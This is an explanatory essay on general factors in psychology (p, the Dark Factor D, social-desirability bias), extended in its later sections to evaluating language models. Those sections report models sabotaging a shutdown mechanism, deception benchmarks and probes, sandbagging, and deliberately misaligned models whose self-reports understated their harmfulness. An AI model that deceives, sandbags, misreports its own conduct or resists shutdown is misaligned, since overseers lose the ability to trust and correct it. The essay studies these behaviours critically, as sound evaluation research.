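Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2023) describe in *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* how they arrived at p. In the 1990s they tested and rejected a one-factor model of mental disorders in young adults from the Dunedin Study, a long-running project in New Zealand. When the participants were 38, the data suggested three factors: internalizing problems such as depression and anxiety, externalizing problems such as substance dependence, and disordered thought. The three correlated at roughly .5 to .8. A higher-order model would not run properly, so the team followed another group's example and used a bifactor model. They published the result in 2014 and named the general factor after Spearman's g.

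In that model the factor specific to disordered thought collapsed. Made-up correlations in the same range show how this can happen. Suppose disordered thought correlates .80 with internalizing and .75 with externalizing, and those two correlate .60 with each other. By the formula used earlier for the Dark Triad, disordered thought loads √(.80 × .75 / .60) = 1.00 on the general factor, which leaves nothing for a specific factor. If internalizing and externalizing correlated .55 instead, the loading would be 1.04, which is impossible. This problem may well explain both the collapsed factor and the failure of the higher-order model.

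Negative loadings arise in a similar way. If two statements from the same group load .8 and .7 on the general factor, they should correlate at least .56. If they correlate .50, the product of their specific loadings must be −.06, so one of those loadings is negative. Taken literally, a negative loading would mean that agreeing with a statement about disordered thought is evidence against having the specific form of disordered thought.

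When a specific factor vanishes, the meaning of the general factor changes. Greene and colleagues argue that p in the 2014 model was an unplanned stand-in for disordered thought, so the later suggestion that p reflects disordered thought was largely circular. As a remedy, Michael Eid and colleagues proposed in 2017 that researchers choose one group of indicators in advance as the reference and give it no specific factor. The general factor then has a clear meaning, but that meaning comes from the reference group. A researcher who chose psychopathy as the reference for the dark traits would be studying how far the other traits resemble psychopathy.

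### Harder tests of p

Watts, Poore and Waldman (2019), in *Riskier Tests of the Validity of the Bifactor Model of Psychopathology*, tested p by stricter standards than good fit. They required the general and specific factors to be reliable, and the general factor to improve predictions of outside criteria such as personality, aggression and antisocial behaviour. They compared the bifactor models with a correlated-factors model of the same data, parents' ratings of 2,498 young people. In the bifactor models, either the general factor or the specific factors tended to be unstable and hard to interpret. With rare exceptions, the bifactor models explained nothing that the correlated factors did not.

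Another test is to remove one indicator at a time. If p is general, leaving out one scale of many should hardly change it, as Spearman's principle of the indifference of the indicator implies. Watts and colleagues did this with parents' ratings and compared the loadings before and after, using a coefficient that equals 1 when the pattern is the same. The values ranged from .11 to 1.00, so removing some scales produced what was in practice a different factor.

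The content of p also varies from study to study. It was close to disordered thought in the Dunedin data and close to distress in the study that inspired the Dunedin team. In *Defining the p-factor*, borderline and paranoid personality symptoms and mania had the highest loadings in the one-factor model. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* (2026), intrusive thoughts and depression had the highest loadings, and the researchers doubt that their general factor is the p that the theory describes. *A critical evaluation of the p-factor literature* (Watts, Greene and colleagues, 2023) lists poor replication and the habit of equating good fit with validity among the field's main problems.

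The best defence of p does not rely on model fit. Caspi and colleagues say that the idea of p became confused with the bifactor model, and that researchers will not discover what p is by "dueling over statistical models". Using data on 2,232 British twins, they compared one-factor, higher-order and bifactor versions and found that p was much the same in all of them, including in how it related to family history and childhood adversity. They are wary of interpreting the specific factors.

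This answers the charge that p exists only in bifactor models. It doesn't show that p is a cause, since each version is roughly a weighted total of the same symptoms, and such totals tend to agree. The conclusion that the p factors will be similar also assumes the same sample and content. A disposition that doesn't depend on its indicators should stay the same when the content changes.

Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends p more directly. He points out that the eight lowest loadings in the critics' survey of earlier studies all came from one Dutch data set, and that six of them were teachers' ratings. The general factors were nearly identical in four groups of Swedish men born in different periods, each with some 300,000 to 440,000 men, and their relation to intelligence ranged only from −.17 to −.20. He also notes that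 the test of removing one scale at a time had been tried in only one sample. After applying it to ten more data sets and reviewing the other objections, he concludes that p is psychometrically sound.

Pettersson makes a good case that p replicates when researchers measure the same disorders in comparable people. But if the correlations among the disorders replicate, any summary of them will too. His more interesting evidence is that p predicts later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses beyond what the specific factors predict, even though different people supplied the earlier and later information. This makes p worth measuring, but the same would be true of an index of overall impairment, which is the most plausible interpretation of p according to *The general factor of psychopathology* (2020), a review of the evidence.

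Some researchers now use the bifactor model without relying on its fit. *Disentangling shared and unique effects of parenting on psychopathology* (2026) uses it to separate parenting's relationship to problems in general from its relationship to particular kinds of problems. This is a sensible use that requires no view about whether p is real.

### How D does on the same checks

D reappeared in new samples of many thousands of people, and random subsets of its questionnaire statements gave nearly the same scores. It also predicts choices about real money, so the evidence for it isn't limited to questionnaires predicting other questionnaires.

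The specific factors in the D model do badly, as they do in models of p, and several vanished, including the one for psychopathy. Moshagen and colleagues can reply that this fits their theory, which puts everything malevolent into D. But it also raises the question Greene and colleagues asked about disordered thought, which is whether the general factor is a stand-in for one of the traits it is supposed to explain.

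A better way to test whether D depends on which traits are included is to remove whole traits, starting with psychopathy, then refit the model and see whether the loadings of the remaining statements change. Random subsets can't test this, because a random half of the statements still includes some from nearly every trait. If the loadings don't change, D is not just psychopathy. If the factor shifts towards greed or entitlement, it is a summary that depends on the traits included.

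The evidence on prediction for D is stronger than anything in the early work on p, but it doesn't show how much all the traits together would add. Watts, Poore and Waldman compared p with all the correlated factors at once, whereas Hilbig and colleagues, in the study of 58 traits, added the traits to D one at a time. Each trait added very little, but the combined gain could be substantial or close to nothing, depending on how much the small gains overlap. Testing a model with all the traits and no D on new participants would show how large the combined gain is.

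### Results that a general factor forbids

Good fit is weak evidence because a bifactor model can fit almost any pattern of positive correlations. Bonifay and colleagues quote the psychologists Roberts and Pashler, who wrote that if a theory "does not constrain possible outcomes, the fit is meaningless". A test is risky when the theory rules out some result that could easily occur.

The general-factor account rules out some patterns of correlation between the dark traits and other outcomes. If an outcome is related to the traits only through D, then by the product rule from the study of 58 traits, each trait's correlation with the outcome must equal the trait's loading on D times D's correlation with the outcome.

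Suppose D correlates .50 with some outcome, and three traits load .8, .6 and .4 on D. If the traits are related to the outcome only through D, their correlations with the outcome must be .40, .30 and .20. The correlations among the traits do not guarantee this order.

The 58 traits came close to fitting this rule when people divided money, but the Dark Triad did not fit it for misconduct at work. Narcissism loaded .46 on the triad's common factor and correlated .35 with misconduct, so under the rule the factor would have to correlate .35 / .46 = .76 with misconduct. Psychopathy, which loaded .92, should then have correlated about .70 with misconduct, but it correlated only .06. The unusual psychopathy samples may account for some of that gap, and three traits are a poor measure of D, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

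A defender of D can still attribute the gap to the part of narcissism that D doesn't account for, unless researchers said in advance that D alone should explain misconduct.

The same rule applies to causes. If an upbringing, a gene or a training programme makes people less greedy and less spiteful by working through D, it should also make them less psychopathic, because psychopathy is the trait closest to D.

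## Whether self-report and the wish to look good create the factor

Most of the evidence that dark traits correlate comes from self-reports, and people differ in how they answer questionnaires as well as in how they behave. A decade before anyone proposed D, psychologists were debating whether differences in how people answer create a general factor of personality, and some of the tests they devised also work for D.

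### How answering habits make unrelated statements correlate

In a hypothetical questionnaire, people respond to the statements "I take credit for other people's work" and "I laugh when someone gets hurt" on a five-point scale. In this example, the two behaviours are unrelated, and people's honest answers to each statement have a variance of 1.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Suppose two answers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If half the participants lower both answers by one point to look good, this adds .25 to each variance and .25 to the covariance, so the correlation rises from 0 to .25 / 1.25 = .20.

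Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever it says. If half the participants add a point to both answers, the correlation is again .20. If the researcher rewords the second statement as "I feel bad when someone gets hurt" and reverses its scoring, the habitual agreers score as darker on the first statement and less dark on the second, and the correlation becomes −.20. In a questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of statement, these effects roughly cancel. Rewording does not remove the effect of social desirability, because someone who wants to look good will agree with the new version and still score as less dark.

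Halo is the effect of a rater's overall opinion of someone on every specific rating. Suppose a teacher rates the half of her pupils she likes one point too high on both neatness and honesty, and the other half one point too low. If the two qualities are unrelated, and accurate ratings of each would have a standard deviation of one point, her ratings of them will correlate .50. Self-ratings can also have a halo, which comes from a person's general opinion of himself.

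### The general factor of personality

Questionnaire scores on the Big Five personality traits tend to correlate, although psychologists usually treat the traits as separate dimensions. In 2007 Janek Musek of the University of Ljubljana gave hundreds of people several personality questionnaires and found that a single factor explained much of the variance. He called it the "Big One", according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Rushton and Irwing then reported a similar factor in published data from many other questionnaires. People who score high on this general factor of personality are sociable, friendly, hard-working, open-minded and emotionally stable. These are all qualities a person might like to have, so the factor may partly reflect a wish to look good.

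Revelle and Wilt (2010), in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality*, objected that Musek had relied on the size of the first principal component, which can be the same whether or not a general factor exists. The first component of six scores has an eigenvalue of 2.5 if they all correlate .30, but also if they form two unrelated groups of three with correlations of .75 inside each group. Omega hierarchical is .72 in the first case and 0 in the second. Across the personality data that Musek and Rushton had used, it averaged .38, compared with .73 for tests of mental ability. In one of the questionnaires, emotional health loaded .99 on the supposed general factor and the other two broad traits loaded .18 and .24, so the factor was little more than emotional health.

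Reversing the scoring of some statements can also make a general factor appear. Revelle and Wilt simulated 24 statements spread evenly around a circle, which is the pattern two unrelated dimensions produce, and correctly got an omega hierarchical of 0. When they reversed the scoring of half the statements, omega hierarchical rose to .72, because reversing folds the circle in half and leaves all the statements pointing in roughly the same direction. Personality researchers do something similar when they reverse-score neuroticism as emotional stability so that all five traits run from bad to good.

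These objections are weaker against D. The content of a dark statement determines which way to score it, so researchers can't choose the direction. The published loadings of the 70-statement D questionnaire also imply an omega hierarchical of about .95. Much of that is due to the questionnaire's length and how its developers chose the statements, but D is clearly a much stronger statistical factor than the Big One. The concern that people's wish to look good contributes to D is harder to dismiss.

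### What neutral wording does to the factor

If the general factor of personality comes from social desirability, it should shrink when questionnaire statements no longer have an obviously good answer. Bäckström and Björklund (2020) tested this in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* with questionnaires they had reworded. For example, "Like order" became "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which sounds less like a virtue. They measured how much adding a general factor improved the comparative fit index of a Big Five model, and counted a gain above .02 as meaningful.

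| Questionnaire | Fit without a general factor | Fit with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, English | .862 | .875 | .013 |
| Neutral wording, Swedish | .844 | .850 | .006 |
| Standard wording, 50 least evaluative statements | .852 | .914 | .062 |
| Standard wording, 50 most evaluative statements | .817 | .942 | .125 |
| BFI-2 | .722 | .835 | .113 |

The two middle rows are especially informative because they come from the same 6,044 Swedish participants and the same pool of 100 statements. The more evaluative half of the statements gained twice as much from a general factor as the other half. Bäckström and Björklund also describe an experiment in which rewording statements neutrally made the factor disappear and making them evaluative again brought it back.

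Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021) reply in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?* that neutral wording shrinks the factor but never eliminates it. Some shared variance did remain in the neutral questionnaires. But when Bäckström and Björklund tried to extract a general factor from the Swedish one, some traits loaded positively and others negatively, so the remaining shared variance did not form a single dimension from bad to good.

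Van der Linden and colleagues argue more convincingly that socially desirable answers may describe socially desirable behaviour. They think the factor reflects emotional intelligence, which would help a person to be calm, friendly and reliable all at once. They cite studies in which the factor predicted job performance and objectively measured delinquency. A habit of flattering oneself in questionnaires should not predict either. Bäckström and Björklund themselves leave open whether the measurement method alone produces the factor.

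### What remains when several people do the rating

Simsek, Koydemir and Schutz (2012) point out that researchers can separate a trait from the method of measuring it by having several people rate each person. Suppose, for example, that people's ratings of their own kindness and diligence correlate .30. Their self-ratings correlate .50 with a friend's ratings of the same trait, but a self-rating of one trait correlates only .10 with the friend's rating of the other. If the two raters' biases are independent, the traits themselves correlate .10 / .50 = .20. The traits then account for .10 of the original .30, and halo accounts for the other .20.

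Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, did this with real data and found that halo was mostly specific to each rater. Raters agreed moderately on two narrower factors, one linking agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the other linking extraversion and openness. Biesanz and West (2004) had found that the Big Five were uncorrelated once they combined several people's ratings. A meta-analysis by Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012) found only weak support for a general factor across raters.

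Van der Linden and colleagues object that such studies often control for each rater's view of the specific traits, which removes the general factor along with the bias. They prefer to compare total scores directly, and report that self-ratings and other people's ratings overlap substantially. But total scores can agree even when there is no general factor. If the five traits were completely unrelated and two raters' scores correlated .50 on each, their totals would also correlate .50. If halo also supplied a fifth of the variance in every rating, the totals would still correlate .28. A much better test is to correlate one person's rating of one trait with another person's rating of a different trait.

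Asking a friend instead of the person doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality*, people differentiate less between traits when they rate others than when they rate themselves, so a friend's ratings may contain even more halo. Combining raters whose biases differ helps, but two friends who have discussed the person may share a halo, which would then look like a trait.

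Most of the Big One therefore seems to come from how people evaluate themselves and others, though different raters may agree on a small remainder. *Beyond metacognition*, a study of how students adapt to learning, still treats the general factor as a real feature of people, while Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains of an "unfortunate tendency to reify" such structures.

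### Wording and samples in the research on D

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, was a reasonable worry about the 2018 study of D, because only 10 of its 93 statements described the less dark option. Suppose this habit supplied a tenth of the variance in every answer. The correlation between two statements would then rise by .10 if they were worded in the same direction and fall by .10 if they were worded in opposite directions. Averaged over all 4,278 pairs of statements, the habit would add about .06 to the correlation.

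Moshagen and colleagues largely removed this problem in 2019 by balancing the wording. Of the 162 statements in the pool, 81 described the less dark option, so the average false correlation from acquiescence would have been almost zero. Acquiescence therefore can't explain the average loading of .50 on the first factor, which implies a typical correlation of about .25 between statements. The shorter questionnaires kept the balance, with 35 reversed statements out of 70, 17 out of 35 and 8 out of 16.

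The samples are a weaker point, because the statements were chosen using answers from unpaid website visitors who had come to find out how dark they were. This may have encouraged honesty, since they were anonymous and had little reason to fool themselves, but some surely enjoyed seeing how evil they could appear. If 2% of visitors always chose the darkest answer, and honest answers averaged 2 on the five-point scale with a variance of 1, two statements that were unrelated among honest visitors would correlate at about .15. The researchers excluded people who answered too quickly, failed attention checks or always chose the same option, but someone who read each statement and picked the darker end would have passed these checks.

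Paid participants had less reason to do this, but they made up only about a quarter of the 6,838 people whose answers the researchers used to confirm the final questionnaire's factor structure. The other 5,190 were again website visitors. Researchers could easily fit the model to the paid participants alone and see whether the loadings change.

The retest correlation of .95 came from the 77 of 130 paid participants who returned. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from .92 to .97. A high retest correlation is still no evidence against bias. Anusic and colleagues found that halo is also stable over short intervals, so people may flatter themselves to the same degree both times.

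### Whether people's conduct matches their answers

Balanced wording does not remove the effect of social desirability. The desirable answer to a statement like "I enjoy hurting people" is obvious, and it would be hard to make the statement more neutral without changing what it measures. Researchers could instead check whether the least desirable statements load most strongly on D, as one would expect if the factor were partly a willingness to admit to bad things. But this result would be ambiguous, because those statements may also be the best indicators of a real disposition.

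Halo should push narcissism and psychopathy apart, because someone with an inflated opinion of himself should agree that he is exceptional and deny that he is cruel. Yet among the Serbian students Gojković and colleagues studied, even the admiration-seeking part of narcissism correlated .41 with psychopathy. Halo is unlikely to have produced that correlation and may have lowered it. The same effect could also partly explain why narcissism has had such low loadings on the common factor of the Dark Triad.

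The best evidence that the factor is not purely an artefact of self-report and the wish to look good is that D correlates with how people behave when their choices have consequences. In the three tasks of the 2019 study, D correlated .43 with dividing money selfishly, .22 with making sadistic choices and .34 with cheating. The 537 people who divided money played for £4 per 100 points. The 498 people in the cheating task tossed coins at least ten days after answering the D statements.

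The coin task is the most informative of these about bias. Because the tosses were private, someone who cared only about looking good could deny every dark statement and then lie about the coins with little risk to their reputation. If low D scores came mainly from such people, low scorers should have cheated about as often as high scorers, but they cheated less. A few participants may have worried that a lucky result would look suspicious, but that effect seems too small to explain a correlation of .34.

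The allocation task also limits how much of the variance in D scores can be irrelevant bias. If bias is unrelated to how people divide money, the correlation of .43 means that at least 18% (.43²) of the variance must come from something else. That minimum assumes this other source predicts the choices perfectly, which no trait does. If it correlated .60 with selfish choices, still very high for a personality trait, it would have to make up about half the variance in D.

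So D scores reflect a good deal about how people behave. But a total of several unrelated traits could also predict selfishness, so this doesn't settle how much of the overlap between the dark traits is real. Moshagen and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that all their measures of D were self-reports, and their later German study added ratings by others. As with the Big One, agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings on a person's total would not be enough to show that the overlap is real. It would be stronger evidence if people who call themselves greedy had friends who independently call them spiteful.

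### When willingness to admit things is part of the trait

Researchers usually deal with social desirability by measuring it separately and removing it statistically. For dark traits, this may remove part of the trait itself. A person high in D has beliefs that justify harming others. If he thinks the people he cheats were stupid to trust him, he may feel little shame in admitting that he cheats them. He may also care less about what the researchers think of him. In that case, his frankness comes from the same disposition as his conduct, and correcting for it would make D look weaker than it is.

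This is different from two equally selfish people answering differently because one of them is easily embarrassed. The less embarrassed person will look darker on every scale without behaving any worse, which adds a false factor. Anusic and colleagues drew a similar distinction for halo, which correlated more strongly with self-esteem than with the Big Five. They concluded that halo reflects an overly positive view of oneself as well as a bias in ratings.

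Bias could also make D look weaker. Dishonest people have the most to hide, and a clever Machiavellian applying for a job would presumably claim to be honest. Such answers would resemble an honest applicant's, which would lower the correlations between the dark traits. People have little reason to lie in anonymous research, so a factor found there may not appear in the same form when a job or a prison sentence depends on the answers.

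Researchers could test the two explanations of frankness by asking people to admit to embarrassing but harmless things, such as odd habits or silly fears. If willingness to admit to these predicts D scores but not selfish choices with real money, frankness is adding a false factor. If it predicts both, frankness is at least partly a sign of the disposition, and researchers should not simply subtract it from the scores.

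## Whether human trait tests and automated judges measure dispositions in language models

Researchers began giving dark-trait questionnaires to language models in 2022, and the early results conflicted. OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 scored above the human average on most of the Dark Triad, but ChatGPT, which ran on models from the same series, scored low on D. Small changes to the context, the random seed or the temperature (a setting for how much an answer varies by chance) also shifted models' trait scores substantially in studies reviewed in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025).

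Those models are long out of date, but it is still unclear what such a score means. Many researchers now test models' behavior instead and use a second language model to judge the answers. Both trait tests and automated judging can produce a false general factor if the same error affects every indicator.

### What a comparison with people assumes

A claim that a model scores above the human average assumes measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the trait in the same way in every group compared. For example, a person who agrees with the statement "I tell people what they want to hear" may well be flattering others to exploit them. A language model may agree because its developers trained it to follow instructions and satisfy users, so its answer could be accurate without indicating exploitation.

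Suppose that people's answers to this statement on a five-point scale follow

answer = 2 + 0.8 × D + remainder

where D is measured in standard deviations from the human average. If a model's average answer is 3.6, the same equation gives it a D of (3.6 − 2) / 0.8 = 2, higher than about 98% of people. But if the model answers 3.6 only because it follows instructions, D has nothing to do with it.

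Comparing two groups' averages requires the starting point (2) and the loading (0.8) to be the same in both groups, while comparing how strongly a trait relates to other things requires only equal loadings. Moshagen and colleagues chose statements for D that worked similarly for men and women and across countries, but this is not evidence that the statements work for a language model, which has no income, rivals or childhood. Testing this properly would require answers from hundreds of models, and it isn't clear that ten versions of one model should count as ten respondents.

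Tests of behaviour have the same problem. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists several processes that can produce the same suspicious output: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, acting on a learned habit of finishing the task, or pursuing a real internal goal. In one experiment, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

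Gupta and colleagues also checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that would make the requested action dishonest. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Only the judge is told that the client never made the donation. A model that shows the certificate is following a reasonable instruction, but the judge counts this as deception.

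Measures based on a model's internal activity can also be unreliable. Some researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect deception from this activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm or an actor reciting a scripted lie. On several of these tests, both probes labelled 87% to 100% of the honest examples as deceptive.

### Whether a model's answers predict its behaviour

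Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and be helpful. After tuning, the models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, 0.5 higher in agreeableness and 1 lower in neuroticism. All three changes make a respondent look good. The tuned models' answers also varied less when the researchers repeated the questions.

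The traits also became more closely related. Before tuning, self-reported self-control correlated reliably only with conscientiousness and agreeableness. After tuning, it correlated positively with agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and negatively with neuroticism. This resembles the general factor of personality in people, in which all the desirable traits go together. Training could produce this pattern by improving behaviour generally. It could also produce it by teaching models to describe themselves favourably, if this tendency varies between models or prompts. In people, psychologists would call this bias social desirability, though a model's answers can show it without the model wishing to look good.

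To test whether models' answers to trait tests matched their behavior, Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, bias in associating names with good or bad words, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, whether that confidence stayed the same on review, and whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

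Some larger models did better. The relations went in the same direction as in humans in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's result was clearly better than chance. Even if none of 12 independent models had any real relation, the chance that at least one would do this well would be about one in four (1 − .975¹² ≈ .26).

These results are weaker evidence against self-reports than they seem. Each model's percentage depends on small differences between repeated runs of that model, whereas studies of people compare different people. Suppose self-reports correlate .80 with behaviour across a varied set of models. If a single model's self-reports vary only a fifth as much, the same relation would give a correlation of only about .26 within that model. The study shows that small changes in a model's self-description barely predict its behaviour,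 but larger differences between models might still be informative.

Han and colleagues also instructed models to adopt a personality, which produced much larger changes in self-reports. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as far more agreeable, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user. Models told to show self-control described themselves as more self-controlled but took about as many risks as before. They also rated themselves as less agreeable, although self-control and agreeableness had been positively correlated in the earlier comparison. A correlation between two self-reported traits is evidently not enough to predict how changing one will affect the other.

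### Misaligned models that describe themselves as harmful

The best evidence that self-reports can be valid comes from models that researchers deliberately misaligned. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Both datasets caused emergent misalignment. The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse it.

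At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models chose harmful options in hypothetical situations, and how harmful the models said they were. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Judged harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .92 | .62 |
| Then correct answers | .43 | .09 | .14 |
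| Insecure code | .39 | .19 | .36 |
| Then secure code | .24 | .05 | .23 |

Across all 15 models, including the three original ones, self-rated and judged harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. The prompt contained no examples of the models' own bad behaviour, so they could not have inferred their self-ratings from it. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .5 to .9, and this range understates the uncertainty because the models are all variants of the same three.

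Part of the rise in self-rated harmfulness could come from confusion. A model that answered at random would score about .50, while the original models scored near zero. The models trained on insecure code often gave random or irrelevant answers, and their average of .36 is still on the harmless side of neutral. Confusion can't explain the trivia result as easily, because the largest trivia model's scores ranged from .56 to .89 on six scales, such as good versus evil and helpful versus unhelpful.

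But the trivia models had learned to give wrong answers. If a model would normally call itself harmless, that habit would make it call itself harmful, even if its answers didn't reflect how it behaves. Researchers could test this by asking it neutral questions about itself, such as which languages it can write in. If it gets those wrong too, its description of itself as harmful is much weaker evidence of how it behaves.

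The corrective training lowered the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness to .14, but their judged harmfulness only to .43. The largest model's judged harmfulness fell to .18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about .55 while describing themselves as mostly harmless. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-reports would have thought these models were much safer than they were.

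The question format also affected the results. The trivia models looked most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they had to give a number. The researchers alternated the order of the options so that a tendency to pick the first one would not make a model look better or worse. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend using self-reports alongside tests of behaviour, which seems right, since a deceptive model could also lie about itself.

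### How a judge can create a general factor

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios rather than relying on self-reports. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each conversation and rated it from 1 to 5. Petrova and Burden reported a general factor of alignment in these ratings.

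An automated judge can show a halo effect, like the teacher who rated the pupils she liked as both neater and more honest. Petrova and Burden's judge scored each conversation separately, so an impression could carry over from one behaviour to another only through something the conversations shared, such as a model's polite and careful tone. Even a small effect of this kind would meaningfully affect the results.

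Suppose the 37 behaviours are completely unrelated. The judge's liking for some models' tone supplies 5% of the variance in its scores for single conversations, and the other 95% varies independently from one conversation to the next. Each behaviour's score is an average over about 24 conversations. Averaging reduces the independent part to .95 / 24 ≈ .04, but leaves the halo at .05 because a model's tone is the same each time. The correlation between any two behaviours is then

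.05 / (.05 + .04) ≈ .56

If there were also real differences between the models on each behaviour, as large as the halo but independent across behaviours, the correlation would still be .36. In either case, the correlation would produce a general factor that reflected only tone.

To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had people rate 50 of the conversations, with five raters for each. The judge's scores correlated .84 with the average human rating, and 84% of its scores were within one point of that average. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish better answers from worse ones roughly as people do.

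Agreement about the reasons was much lower. Each scenario came with lists of good features and possible failures, and the judge and the people marked which ones they saw in the answer. Petrova and Burden measured agreement with F1, which is 1 when two sets of marks match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. F1 was .69 for the good features and .11 for the failures. If the judge and the people had each marked 18 failures, an F1 of .11 would mean they agreed on two.

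This would be expected if both were scoring an overall impression and looking for reasons afterwards, but it doesn't prove a halo effect. The sample included only eight clear failures, which may have left little to agree on, and Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria or the rating interface could also explain the result. The .84 doesn't rule out a halo effect either. The same polite tone may raise both people's ratings and the judge's, and 50 conversations are too few to check the judge on 37 behaviours separately.

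Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 conversations. The two models' scores correlated .77 and .72, respectively, with those of Claude Opus 4.5. All three judges rated Claude models higher than others by a similar amount, so Claude Opus 4.5 does not seem to have favoured its own family. However, a halo effect shared by all three judges would give the same result.

As with human raters, a better test would compare one judge's honesty scores with another judge's safety scores. This would rule out a halo effect specific to one judge but not one that both judges share, so it would also be worth having people score some of the behaviours.

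### Separate rubrics and a second judge

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, designed a benchmark, EMERGE, that relies less on a judge's general impressions. It covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, each with its own scoring instructions. For hallucination, for example, the judge compares the model's answer with the correct one, which is less subjective than rating how well aligned an answer is. Two judges from different companies, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, score every answer, and neither is among the models being tested.

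The judges agreed well with each other about which answers were misaligned. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, averaged .80 across the eight behaviours. Each judge's kappa with a human annotator was only about .60. On deception, agreement with the human was .44 for Llama and .36 for GPT-4.1 mini, though the human comparison used only about 22 answers per behaviour.

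The lower agreement with the human could mean that the judges share a bias, or that this one annotator was unusual. The extra difficult cases in the annotator's set don't seem to explain it, because agreement fell for both judges when Domingues and colleagues reweighted the cases to their normal proportions, though that estimate is imprecise. Two judges are better than one for exposing individual quirks, but their agreement can't replace a larger set of human ratings.

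Separate instructions don't remove every shared influence on the scores. For four of the behaviours, including dangerous content and abusive language, EMERGE counts a refusal as good behaviour, so a model that refuses more requests of every kind will score better on all four. This tendency to refuse would make the four scores correlate even if nothing else did. It may be a real and useful disposition, but it is narrower than being well aligned. EMERGE leaves refusals out of the calculation for the other four behaviours.

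### What changes with the cut-off

Results also depend on how researchers turn a judge's scores into a rate of misbehaviour. A common rule is to count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers, from a model fine-tuned on unpopular tastes in art and music, and got four different rates:

| Judge | Stricter boundary rule | Looser boundary rule |
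|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The main difference between the two rules is whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned. This matters because judges often give round scores. For another model, fine-tuned on legal data, switching rules alone changed the misalignment rate from 27% to 42%. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging all the scores a judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. The average is rarely exactly 30, and with this method both rules gave 33% for the legal model. EMERGE uses the same method.

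These shifts make it risky to compare rates from different studies, but they have less effect on which models rank as worse. In EMERGE, both judges ranked the eight models in the same order, and changing the cut-offs at most swapped neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment in the same 7 of 23 fine-tuned models whether it used average scores or the share of answers below a cut-off. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a further round of training reduced misalignment in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

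A general factor depends on how models compare across behaviours. If a harsher judge lowers every model's score by the same amount, the correlations don't change, so choosing a different cut-off is unlikely to create or remove a factor. A halo effect is a more serious problem because it raises some models above others on every behaviour, and that order can persist whatever cut-off researchers choose.

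## Whether misbehaviour across released language models forms one factor

Researchers can look for a general misalignment factor by treating each released language model as a respondent, with its scores on tests of conduct taking the place of a person's scores on questionnaire scales. Five studies from 2026 did this, with between 16 and 134 models. Two found one factor, two found several, and one found nothing distinguishable from chance. The researchers tested different behaviours in different models and scored them differently, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

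### The case for one factor

Petrova and Burden have the strongest result. Across 24 models, 95.3% of the 666 pairs of behaviours they measured (37 behaviours in all) correlated positively, with an average correlation of .54. For comparison, the three correlations in O'Boyle and colleagues' review of the Dark Triad average .37. The first principal component captured 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. In parallel analysis, the first eigenvalue was 22.28, against 5.34 for random data, and no other component exceeded its random-data value.

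High scores mean good conduct, so this is the misalignment factor with its sign reversed. Strategic deception had one of the two highest loadings, at .96. Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) loaded only .23. Petrova and Burden suggest that developers could test a few well-chosen behaviours instead of all 37, and that training a model to behave better in one respect may improve its behaviour in others.

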